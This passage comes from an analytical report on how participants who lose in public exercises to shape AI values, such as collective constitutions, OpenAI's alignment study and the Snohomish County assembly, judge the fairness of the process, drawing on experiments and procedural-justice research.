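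To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to that document. On average, people agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. Four responses make six pairs, so if that figure counts pairs, a typical participant ordered about five of the six the same way as the language model, while someone ranking at random would average three.

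This is a good level of agreement, but it doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. OpenAI also notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec itself. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

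OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes, and used a language model to check whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a language model found patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, so a view held only by a minority was unlikely to become a proposal.

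Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, other planned changes, practical limits and risks that the data could not show. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority.

There can be good reasons for such a review. A participant may like a persuasive political message in one conversation without considering what happens if someone generates a million of them, which is a risk OpenAI cites. OpenAI also says that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. But a participant whose preference was rejected for such a reason was overruled by the company, not outvoted by other participants. If her view was widely shared, she can't tell herself that more people wanted something else, so the company's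 reasons have to persuade her.

Nobody asked these participants whether they were persuaded, and OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to them. It acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and says that finding out would require asking people about each change and its effects on the model. It also lists legitimacy as a concern, but only because people may find a process with many automated parts hard to interpret. It does not list its own power to reject proposals as a limitation.

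Showing people draft rules should be possible, since OpenAI had earlier described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. It described a process in which anyone at the company can propose changes and staff from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI seems not to have published results from a second round.

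Anthropic kept control too. It told its participants that it would use their rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but the model it trained on them was a small research model. Human raters who compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, so even participants whose rules were used might not have noticed the effect. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The current constitution is mainly the work of Anthropic's staff. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, according to Askell and Carlsmith in *Claude’s constitution*.

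Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on forums that use deliberative polling, in which people answer the same questions before and after a discussion. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the first forum on generative AI, in October 2023. They read briefing materials, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. A second forum, in 2024, covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, and Stanford has since organised one with several companies. Participants also evaluate the event, including the quality of their group's discussion. But a deliberative poll only measures support for each proposal and how it changed. Meta decides what to do with the results, so participants have no final decision to judge as fair or unfair.

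### One vote short in Snohomish County

The civic assembly in Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents, addressed its proposals to a public body rather than a company. It considered how the county government should use AI rather than what values a model should have. The comparison is still useful because participants met in person, argued over three weekends and knew at the end which proposals had failed.

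According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers sent 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group of 40 from the people who replied. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 people took part and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. But *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by KNKX, the local radio station that followed the assembly, counts 29 participants, as does Sanford (2026) in *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*.

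The voting results fit the lower number, 29. Each recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote. One that failed, with 79%, said that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. 23 out of 29 votes rounds to 79%, but no whole number of votes out of 40 does. If all 29 people voted, the 23 who supported the proposal lost because 6 did not support it. One more vote would have raised support to 83%, enough to pass.

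The assembly's final report also lists several dozen recommendations with between 50% and 80% support, under the label "broad support". A county councillor who reads the report can see that the job proposal nearly passed and could still take it up.

Two participants who opposed much of the county's use of AI reacted differently to the process. Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything". By the end, she accepted that this wasn't possible, saw how AI could help with translation, and described the discussions as respectful even though many people didn't share her views. Jessica Rhodes wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres and said that the facilitators had been "very dismissive" of such concerns. The facilitators said they had to stick to what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their free time,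 and after some back-and-forth the facilitators agreed to put them in an appendix.

Two people can't represent the assembly, but their cases show why it matters what losers think they have lost. Moralez's account suggests that she was heard and partly changed her mind. Rhodes objected to the agenda, which the vote could not change. Moralez lost by the preference she arrived with, but perhaps not by the one she had when she voted, so a study of losing participants in a deliberation would have to record both preferences.

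The county council was not bound to adopt the assembly's recommendations. It had passed a resolution to support the process and formally receive the recommendations, and its members said they would consider adopting them into law. The assembly presented its report on 8 July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Some participants told KNKX that they doubted the county's commitment, while others were optimistic.

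An evaluation of the assembly may provide better evidence. An earlier announcement, the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, named FIDE North America, an organisation that supports citizens' assemblies, as the evaluator. If the evaluation included an exit survey, it could compare the 23 people who supported the job proposal with the 6 who didn't, though with such small groups it would be closer to a set of interviews than a statistical test.

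### What the organisers asked afterwards

| Exercise | Who took part | What they decided | How a proposal could lose | What organisers asked afterwards | Losers reported separately? | Who was bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | Principles for a chatbot | Moderation, or too little agreement across two opinion groups | Optional feedback form | No | Nobody beyond a research model |
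| Collective Dialogues, 2023 | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per topic | Guidelines on three topics | Low agreement in one demographic group, or editing by the team | Enjoyment, trust, and use of their input | No | Nobody |
| First Meta and Stanford forum on generative AI, 2023 | About 1,500 people from four countries | Support for proposals, without a binding choice | No formal winners or losers | Quality of the event | No | Nobody |
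| OpenAI's collective alignment study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings of chatbot responses | Too little shared support, or rejection by OpenAI | No fairness results published | No | Nobody |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 40 selected, 29 counted by KNKX | Recommendations on county use of AI | Less than 80% support | Outside evaluation planned | No figures so far | Council agreed only to receive the report |

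None of the five exercises has published a separate fairness rating from people whose proposals lost, though participants in the moral graph trial were at least asked about a result in which their own value might have lost.

Collective Dialogues came closest to addressing this report's question. At the end of each session, participants said whether they agreed with three statements. Overall, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 75% trusted the process and 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately. In the last round, where participants voted on a finished policy, 82% trusted the process.

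That round had winners and losers, since about 78% of participants supported the policy, averaged over the three topics. The published figures leave a wide range for how many of the other 22% trusted the process. The overall rate of 82% is possible if every supporter and only about 18% of the others trusted it, or if about 77% of supporters and all of the others did. Konya and colleagues have released their data, so anyone with the individual answers could find out which is closer to the truth.

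Even then, participants said whether they would trust the process to create a policy that "reflects informed public consensus", which is not quite the same as whether they thought it was fair. Someone who thinks an assistant should answer every question could agree that the policy reflects the consensus and still think it unfair to impose that consensus on everyone.

Huang and colleagues had less evidence. They received no reports of negative experiences through the comment form on their website, but participants voted before the team applied the cut-off, so they could not have used the form that day to complain about the result. The team suggests that low polarisation reduces the risk that groups who feel unrepresented will reject the principles. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The released votes could show whose favourite statements failed, but not what those people thought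 about it.

### How contested proposals disappear

Most of these exercises looked for rules with broad agreement, which also affects any study of people whose values lose. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary participant with the religious value, proposes that a chatbot should answer moral questions in line with the user's religion, and someone else proposes that it should leave religion out. There are 100 voters in two opinion groups, and each voter supports exactly one of the proposals.

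| Proposal | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Total | Majority vote | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's religion | 18 agree (30%) | 36 agree (90%) | 54 | Adopted | 0.27, dropped |
| Leave religion out | 42 agree (70%) | 4 agree (10%) | 46 | Rejected | 0.07, dropped |

If the 100 people decide by majority vote, 46 of them lose, and a researcher could ask those 46 whether the result was fair. Group-aware consensus adopts neither proposal, so none of the 100 gets the rule they wanted. But nobody has lost to anyone else, so there is no obvious group of losers to survey.

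The chatbot still has to respond when the Christian girl asks about abortion. If the constitution has no rule for her case, the answer will depend on more general principles, the model's other training or choices by the developer's staff. Ruth may dislike that answer as much as if she had been outvoted, but she can't trace it to a vote. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions that need a decision but have no consensus, and they suggest that a simple approval vote could replace the consensus score in such cases.

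Requiring broad agreement stops a large group from imposing a rule that a smaller one strongly rejects, which is why Polis uses group-aware consensus. Leaving a contested rule out can also be a fair compromise if people can then choose for themselves. The Model Spec, for instance, separates defaults that users can change from hard rules that they can't. With a default, Ruth could ask the chatbot for religious guidance and another user could ask for none. This doesn't work for a hard rule, because the chatbot must either refuse a request or fulfill it, whoever is asking.

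The rules that pass have losers too, but the more a process favours consensus, the fewer losers there are and the harder it is to measure what they think. In the Collective Dialogues policy on wars, 94% of participants supported a clause on protecting individual privacy. Among 1,000 voters, that leaves about 60 who did not. If a researcher asked those 60 whether the result was fair, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. For the clause with 63% support, there would be about 370 such voters and the margin would be about 5 points.

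Even when only a few people are outvoted on a rule, they can notice the effect. One principle in Anthropic's public constitution is to choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution started telling one. A horror fan who had voted against that principle would have lost a vote that changed how the chatbot behaved.

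For the same reason, high approval of a consensus document is weak evidence that people accept losing. Most respondents are judging rules they already liked, and the document leaves out the questions that divided them. Some projects have shown more of the disagreement. Snohomish County's report includes the proposals that fell short and the environmental appendix. Konya and colleagues showed their final voters a selection of participants' reasons for and against each policy. Another of OpenAI's grantees, the Generative Social Choice team, developed a method that presents a few main positions instead of a single agreed one.

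Organisers could also show each participant a failed proposal that she had supported, tell her whether a moderator, a vote or the company had stopped it, and ask whether that was fair. Her answer might well depend on which of them had stopped it.

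## Experiments that vary the process or the result

A survey taken after a public exercise can't separate the effect of losing from differences that losers brought with them, because everybody has gone through the same process and seen the same result. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign which of two processes people go through, or whether they win or lose. The groups are then alike on average beforehand, so any difference in their ratings beyond chance comes from whatever was randomised. In the four-coefficient model, randomising the process gives b, how much a better process raises losers' ratings, provided that researchers look at losers separately. Randomising the result gives c, the winner-loser gap under the weaker process. Researchers have to randomise both to get a clean estimate of d, the change in that gap when the process improves.

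Researchers cannot change the religion of Ruth, the imaginary participant whose religious value lost, so they can only vary the result she sees. They usually have to invent that result, because no developer would let chance decide how a chatbot answers questions about abortion. Experiments therefore allow a fair comparison but lack real consequences. Some of the most useful ones study topics other than AI values.

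### Showing losers who disagreed with them

Fulay and colleagues ran the experiment that deals most directly with losers' consent. Through Prolific, they recruited 181 US residents with at least a year of work experience, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three work policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. After each vote, they saw a decision that went against them.

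The researchers tested two additions to this bare vote. One was a spoken interview of about 45 minutes, in which an AI interviewer asked people about their lives, their work and their views on the policies. The other was a visual display that showed the interviewees as figures, placed according to how much a language model predicted from their transcripts that they would support the policy. Before seeing the decision, participants had to open three profiles: a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between. They could hear these people describe their experiences in their own voices. About a quarter of the sample got both additions, a quarter got neither, and the rest got one.

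The table shows how each group's trust in the process differed from that of the group that got neither addition. The differences are adjusted for demographics and earlier opinions and given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0 | 0.71 |
| Interview | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Among people who had not had the interview, the display raised trust by 0.71 (90% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01) and understanding of how the decisions came about by 0.77. Among those who had, it raised trust by only 0.18, because the interaction between the display and the interview was −0.53. Averaged over everyone, the display raised trust by about 0.45.

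The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. Agreement with the statement "I felt heard during this process" rose by almost two points on a seven-point scale. But trust rose by only 0.19 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the moral graph trial, a private conversation with an attentive chatbot might account for the good ratings. If people reacted the same way there, the interview would help explain why they felt well represented, but not why they accepted the result.

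The display had less effect on people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took the loss harder, but the difference could also come from recruitment. The researchers invited interviewed people back a week later and recruited new people for the groups without an interview. Those who returned had already spent up to an hour on the project and agreed to let other participants hear their recordings, so they may have differed from the newcomers before anyone saw a decision. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without the display.

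The evidence on consent is weaker than the evidence on trust. With the display, willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34 standard deviations (p = .06), just short of the usual threshold for significance. This measure combines five questions, and the answers to four of them rose by between 0.60 and 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to abide by the specific decisions rose most, but none of the four increases was significant after correction for testing several questions. Agreement that people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with rose by only 0.14 points (interval −0.44 to 0.72). By comparison, agreement with the statement about trusting the legitimacy of the votes, which is part of the trust measure, rose by 1.47 points. So the display clearly persuaded losers that the vote was sound, and it may also have made them somewhat readier to abide by the decisions.

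People reported that their views had shifted a little, but their stated support for the policies hardly changed, so the display did not work by turning losers into supporters. In follow-up interviews, some rejected the decision page's explanation that a majority had voted that way. "That's not a reason," one said. Another felt obliged to honour the result but added that it was still possible to protest and write letters, which closely matches what political scientists call losers' consent.

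The experiment had no winners, so it can't measure the winner-loser gap. Favourability is 0 for everyone, so the terms with c and d drop out of the model and leave only a + b(process). The gap would have stayed the same if the display had also raised winners' trust by 0.71, shrunk by about half a standard deviation if it had raised their trust by 0.2, and grown if it had raised their trust by 1. Losers' answers would have been the same in all three cases.

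The comparison also favored the display because people without it learned almost nothing beyond the result. One of them called the process a "black box". The display gave people voices, life stories, reasons and a picture of how opinion was spread, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. A written paragraph of reasons from the other side might have produced most of the effect.

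The researchers had arranged every vote result. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but decided they must be after hearing their own recording in the display.

### Speaking for oneself or through a representative

Anthis and colleagues compared processes for dividing a budget among AI safety priorities, a question closer to AI values. For deepfakes, for example, participants split the money among better detection tools, teaching people to spot fakes, punishing those who post them, and a right to have them removed. The sample came from Prolific, with quotas meant to match the US population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, the researchers excluded 68 who failed an attention check, leaving 746.

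Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- In direct discussion, the participant argued in a group chat with four AI agents playing other members of the public. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafted and revised the budget.
- With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a similar chat.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and four simulated people and then set the budget alone.

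Every participant tried all three processes, so differences between people can't explain the differences between processes. Participants rated process fairness on the items adapted from Colquitt's scale. Direct discussion scored 0.30 standard deviations above the single AI and representatives scored 0.25 above, so representatives recovered 82% of the fairness gap between the single AI and direct discussion.

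Direct discussion had the highest average for fairness, but its lead over representatives has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.12, so there may be no difference. The order was clearer for satisfaction. On a ten-point scale, people gave direct discussion 7.6, representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Speaking for themselves seems to have increased people's satisfaction more than their sense that the process was fair. Some people disliked being represented, including one who felt that "my agent was steamrolled".

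The discussion was only loosely "direct", because the participant was the only human in it. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare AI representatives with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly. Nobody in the study lost to another real person, and losing to simulated people may be easier or harder to accept.

The study collected most of the data needed to test whether losers thought the process less fair. Participants gave their preferred budget before and after each process, and each process ended with a final budget. The similarity formula would turn these into a favourability score for every participant. But the published results include no test of whether people gave lower fairness ratings when the final budget was further from their own. The researchers plan to release the data, so others should be able to check.

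Anyone who does will have to decide whether to use the budget the participant preferred before the discussion or the one she preferred after it. People's preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 with a representative. In the earlier example, a participant who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 got four equal shares of 25, a similarity of 80. If the discussion moves her to 30, 28, 22 and 20, her similarity rises to 92 and she seems to have lost by 8 points instead of 20, although the group's budget is the same. A process that changes minds will therefore seem to have fewer losers if researchers use the later budget.

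A link between similarity and fairness would not prove that losing lowers the ratings, because the study did not assign similarity at random. People with unusual budgets may be harder to please in general. The study did randomly vary how cooperative each representative was. In simulations, less cooperative agents pulled the group's budget closer to what the people they represented wanted. Human participants with less cooperative agents liked representation more, relative to direct discussion, than the average participant did. This could be because people like getting more of what they want, or because they like watching someone fight for them.

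Before using budgets, Anthis and colleagues asked AI agents, representing simulated people, to write rules for governing large groups of AI agents. The discussions all ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents already agreed. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group they had taken no part in 69% of the time. Simulated people may be easier to satisfy than real ones, but the reason for using budgets is relevant to every exercise that ends in a written list of principles. Such a list can include something for everyone without settling which principle prevails, while a budget has to take money from one priority to give it to another.

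### Changing the voting rule

If a value that loses under one voting rule could win under another, the people who hold it might care which rule the organisers chose. Sharma and colleagues built Inclusive.AI, an online platform for public decisions about AI, partly to compare such rules. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports a comparison of all four combinations of two ways of voting and two ways of distributing voting power. The question being decided was how AI models should interpret political videos.

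In ranked voting, people put the options in order. In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes for an option takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and two take 4. With 100 credits, Ruth could cast ten votes on the question about religion or five votes on each of four questions. A minority that cares a lot can therefore outvote a majority that cares little. If Ruth loses, she knows that other people gave up influence on other questions to outvote her.

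Voting power was either equal or split 20/80, which normally means that a fifth of the people hold four-fifths of the power. Participants then rated the quality of the voting mechanism:

| | Equal power | 20/80 power |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 3.89 | 4.17 |
| Ranked voting | 3.96 | 3.93 |

Surprisingly, a rule with unequal power received the highest rating, but the difference between the two quadratic groups is probably too small to interpret. The groups had 29 and 30 people. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.26 between groups of that size, and the actual difference is 0.28.

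*Aligning AI with Public Values* also reports that quadratic voting with equal power raised trust in the process, with an interaction of 1.15 between quadratic voting and equal power (p = .002). That coefficient must belong to a different measure or depend heavily on other variables in the regression, because the four averages in the table give an interaction of −0.31. Some participants commented that quadratic voting was fair, while others worried about its complexity, its transparency or outside influence.

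These averages combine people whose preferred option won with people whose option lost. A rule could please winners and annoy losers without changing the average. The comparison is therefore some evidence of how people judge voting rules, but very little evidence of how losers judge them.

### Assigning the result at random

A study of social media comes closest to randomising everything needed for the model. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove a post. The researchers recruited them without quotas through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The posts involved hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers picked nine posts, out of 58 candidates, that an earlier group had strongly disagreed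 about.

Each participant saw four decisions, each with a short description of who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a digital jury of Facebook users. Each decision-maker appeared once, in random order. A random draw determined whether the post had stayed up or come down. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were not real.

Participants then rated five statements, including that the decision-maker could be fair and impartial, that it deserved trust, and that Facebook should keep using it. The five answers add up to a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points. Participants also said whether the post should come down.

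Agreement with the decision mattered most. Each step on the five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement added about 1.9 points to the score, so going from one end to the other added about 7.4 points. Among decision-makers, the largest difference was 1.8 points, between experts and algorithms.

The score somewhat overstates the effect of agreement, because one of its five statements was "I am satisfied with the way" the decision-maker had handled the decision, which people will naturally endorse when they like the result. But that statement can account for at most 4 points of the effect. The other four account for at least 3.4 points, nearly twice the largest difference between decision-makers. Pan and colleagues also analysed each statement separately and found results consistent with those for the whole score.

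Researchers can randomly assign decisions, even though they can't assign opinions. Among people who strongly wanted a post removed, a random draw determined who got their way, so those who did and those who didn't would have had similar politics and trust in Facebook, on average. The difference in their ratings is therefore a good estimate of how much an unwelcome decision lowers perceived legitimacy.

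That gap hardly depended on who people were told had decided. For the digital jury, the interaction with agreement was 0.17 per step (standard error 0.24), so the gap over the whole scale was 0.7 points wider than average under a jury, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 2.6. The study is too small to show that the interaction is zero, but it makes it unlikely that telling people a jury had decided would close more than about a sixth of a gap of 7.4 points.

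Pan and colleagues predicted that juries of ordinary users would beat experts because juries are more democratic, but experts scored 1.7 points higher. Participants worried that random users would follow their own beliefs and that nobody had vetted them. One complained that Facebook users tend to be middle-aged. A developer that tells people "the public chose these values" may hear similar objections from those who dislike the values.

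The numbers may not apply directly to AI values. The participants had no part in any process. They read a brief description of a jury, whereas people in a public exercise spend time explaining their views and considering what others think. The decisions also enforced existing rules rather than creating new ones. People might accept a jury's mistake about one post more easily than a rule they disagree with that will apply to millions of conversations, or they might care more about the post because it is concrete.

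### Choosing before knowing who loses

All these experiments measure reactions after people know what they want and whether they got it. Researchers can instead ask people to choose a principle before they know whether it will help or hurt them. People who don't know their place in a society can't choose its rules to favour themselves. The political philosopher John Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance.

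Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five studies with a total of 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Participants joined a game in which four players harvested trees from fields of unequal richness, with an AI assistant that could help some of them. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the players in the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richest fields. Some participants already knew which field they had, while the others chose without knowing and found out afterwards.

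In four of the five studies, people behind the veil more often chose to help the worst-off. The exception was the study that replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

After the round, the researchers gave each participant a random field again and asked which principle they would choose now. For some, the principle that had helped them before would now leave them without help. These were the people with a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, which had enough of them to compare the two principles, the shares that kept their original choice were:

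| Original principle | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Two-thirds of those who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice when it no longer benefited them. The veil made no difference to whether people kept the other principle. Across both principles, people who chose behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice in the first three studies. There was no clear difference in the fourth study, where participants knew that the other players were bots, or in the fifth, which used uninformative labels.

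Participants also explained their original choices in their own words. Those behind the veil who mentioned fairness or equality were more likely to keep a principle after it came to disadvantage them. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness, which leads to choices they stick with.

The figures would look much the same if the veil had changed nobody's mind. For example, a group of 100 people in poor fields might include 50 who always want to help the worst-off and 50 who choose whatever benefits them most. If they know their fields, all 100 choose to help the worst-off. When they are moved to rich fields, only the 50 committed people, or 50%, keep that principle. Behind the veil, the 50 self-interested people have to guess which choice will benefit them, so perhaps 25 choose to help the worst-off. After the move, 50 of the 75 people who chose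 the principle keep it, or 67%. The veil raises the share without changing anyone's attitudes, because fewer self-interested people choose the principle to begin with. In this example, the veil also makes no difference to the people who chose to collect as many trees as possible, since all of them are self-interested and all of them switch.

This filter could still be useful to a developer, who would get principles from people less inclined to drop them. But it wouldn't make anyone more willing to accept a loss. Researchers could test for that by assigning the principle as well as the field and comparing how people on the losing side rated it.

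The game differs from losing a vote on AI values in two ways. Participants had chosen the principle themselves, so nobody had outvoted them. The second choice was also hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping the principle.

The veil also doesn't fit Ruth's case, because an experiment can stop people from knowing which field they will harvest, but it can't make Ruth forget her religion. Organisers could at least ask participants to agree on the method of counting before anyone knows which value is ahead. Ruth would then choose between a simple majority and a test requiring support in every group, without knowing which would save her card.

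### What the experiments estimate and where they conflict

The experiments differ in which parts of the model they can estimate, partly because some of them mix winners and losers. If a share w of the participants won, the average effect of a better process is

average effect = b + w × d

With the invented numbers used earlier (b = 1.5 and d = −1), the better process has an average effect of 1.0 in a sample that is half winners, which understates its effect of 1.5 on losers.

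| Experiment | What varied | What people judged | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulay and colleagues | Display and interview, with a loss for everyone | Trust, understanding, feeling heard, willingness to abide | b |
| Anthis and colleagues | Three ways of setting a budget | Process fairness and satisfaction | b + w × d |
| *Aligning AI with Public Values* | Voting rule and voting power | Quality of the voting mechanism | b + w × d |
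| Pan and colleagues | Decision-maker and decision | Legitimacy, including fairness | b, c and d |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Veil or no veil, then a new field | Whether to choose the same principle again | b for endorsement, mixed with who chose the principle |

Only the content moderation study estimates c and d, and it is not about AI values. None of the five studies randomly assigned people to hear that their own value for an AI system had won or lost and then asked them whether that was fair.

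The studies disagree about how much process matters. Pan and colleagues found that it mattered far less than agreement, while Fulay and colleagues found a large effect on people who all disagreed. To compare them, the legitimacy scores need converting into standard deviations. Opinions about the Facebook posts had a standard deviation of about 1.5, each step of agreement was worth 1.87 points, and agreement explained 27% of the variation in scores. Together these imply

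standard deviation of the score ≈ 1.87 × 1.5 / √0.27 ≈ 5.4 points

On this rough estimate, the difference between experts and algorithms is about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the difference between direct discussion and a single AI in the budget study. Displaying other people's experiences had an average effect of 0.45, or 0.71 without the interview. Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a decision makes a difference of about 1.4. So the results conflict less than they first seem to. Naming a different decision-maker has a small effect, and letting losers hear from the people who disagreed with them has a larger one, but neither effect is nearly as large as that of giving people the decision they wanted.

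The evidence conflicts more seriously over d. In the studies that Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed, a fair process usually mattered more to people who did badly, which would make d negative. The estimates from the content moderation study are just above zero. Perhaps the effect appears only when people have something at stake and have been through the process themselves, as employees and litigants have. The Facebook users had nothing at stake and had not been through the process. If this explanation is right, participants in an exercise on AI values should be somewhere in between, since they take part but rarely feel the consequences.

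The results on being heard also seem to conflict. Older experiments on courts and workplaces led researchers to expect that people who can voice their views will find a process fairer. The AI interview gave people a voice without clearly raising their trust, while people found both direct discussion and representation fairer than the single AI. But the single AI interviewed its participants too, so the interview can't explain the representative's advantage. The representative added an exchange of arguments that the participant could follow, and the successful display also let people hear from the other side. Both findings fit the idea that people want to know what happens to their views after they give them.

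Finally, the Facebook users gave lower ratings to decisions they disliked, whoever had made them, while most of the people who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that principle when it disadvantaged them. In the game, these players gave up a hypothetical bonus for a principle they already believed in. The Facebook users thought the decision itself was wrong, as Ruth would, so they are the better guide to her reaction, even though they were only judging other people's posts.

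## What courts, workplaces and politics show about losers

Most participants in the experiments on AI values gave up nothing when their value lost. Litigants, employees and voters often do give something up when a decision goes against them, and researchers have studied their reactions since the 1970s. Psychologists who began with courts and workplaces concluded that a fair procedure makes a bad outcome much easier to accept. Political scientists tested this on public policies and found that a fair procedure helped far less. It may help least when people see the question as a moral one.

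### The fair process effect

People tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think it was made fairly. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. The research goes back to Thibaut and Walker. According to Colquitt, they recognised that people in a legal dispute judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict.

Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of influence, process control and decision control. Brockner and Wiesenfeld define process control as how far people can present their evidence before the decision, and decision control as a say in the decision itself. A litigant before a judge has process control but no decision control. In the moral graph trial, the interview would give Ruth a good deal of process control, and her votes on other people's cards would add a little decision control.

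Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe an experiment in which Jerald Greenberg gave participants a clerical task and varied whether their pay matched their performance, whether the method of measuring performance was valid, and how considerately the experimenter treated them. He then measured how much money they took that wasn't theirs. They stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Theft is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer because people are unlikely to steal to please a researcher.

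The same pattern, in which procedure matters most to those who did badly, appeared after layoffs and pay freezes, and in samples from Germany, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and the United States. Brockner and Wiesenfeld also note that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the outcome was fair, while their opinion of the institution behind it depends more on whether the procedure was fair. A developer that runs a good public process might therefore improve its reputation with Ruth without making her any happier about how its chatbot answers the Christian girl.

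### Why having a say helps

Researchers usually vary the procedure by giving only some people a voice, meaning a chance to express their views. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value voice because it might change the result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave another explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), which is that an authority shows people they are respected members of the group when it listens to them. So after Ruth learns that her card lost, her interview still has value to her if she wants respect, but not if she only wants influence.

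In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found a way to separate these explanations. Students worked towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some gave their opinion before the goal was set, some only after it was final, and the rest never did. Speaking afterwards couldn't change the goal, so if people cared only about influence, the students who spoke afterwards would have found the procedure no fairer than those who never spoke. If people cared only about respect, the students who spoke afterwards would have found it as fair as those who spoke before.

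Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure fairest, and those who spoke too late to change it still rated it fairer than students with no voice did. Feeling in control of the goal explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so people seem to want both influence and respect.

Studies of work disagree on how much people value voice for its own sake rather than for the control it gives them. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about how their company set budgets. Voice made the procedure seem fairer by giving workers a sense of control, but the survey did not confirm that they valued speaking for its own sake. *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) suggests that people do. In two studies, people assessed their own written assignment after researchers promised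 them one of three levels of influence over its evaluation. Those who appreciated having a say also tended to find the evaluation fairer. But people who find an evaluation fair may simply appreciate everything about it more, so I would give more weight to the 1990 experiment, which varied the timing of voice directly.

### When speaking up changes nothing

A chance to speak can also leave people less satisfied. Robert Folger suggested in 1977 that people who speak up and see nothing change may be more frustrated than people who were never asked. He and his colleagues produced this frustration effect in a 1979 experiment on unfair pay, where having a say left people less satisfied if they then learned that a peer also thought the result unfair.

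This is consistent with the 1990 experiment, where the students who spoke too late to change the goal knew it was final and so had no broken promise to resent. People are more likely to be frustrated when they expect to make a difference. Fulay and colleagues suggested a similar reason why their display had less effect on people who had been through a long interview.

A participant in a public exercise on AI may spend an hour explaining her views and then find that the company rejected them. If she also learns that many others wanted the same thing, her situation is much like that of Folger's participants. Telling people at the start how much influence they will have should reduce the risk of a similar reaction, but it may also make them less keen to take part.

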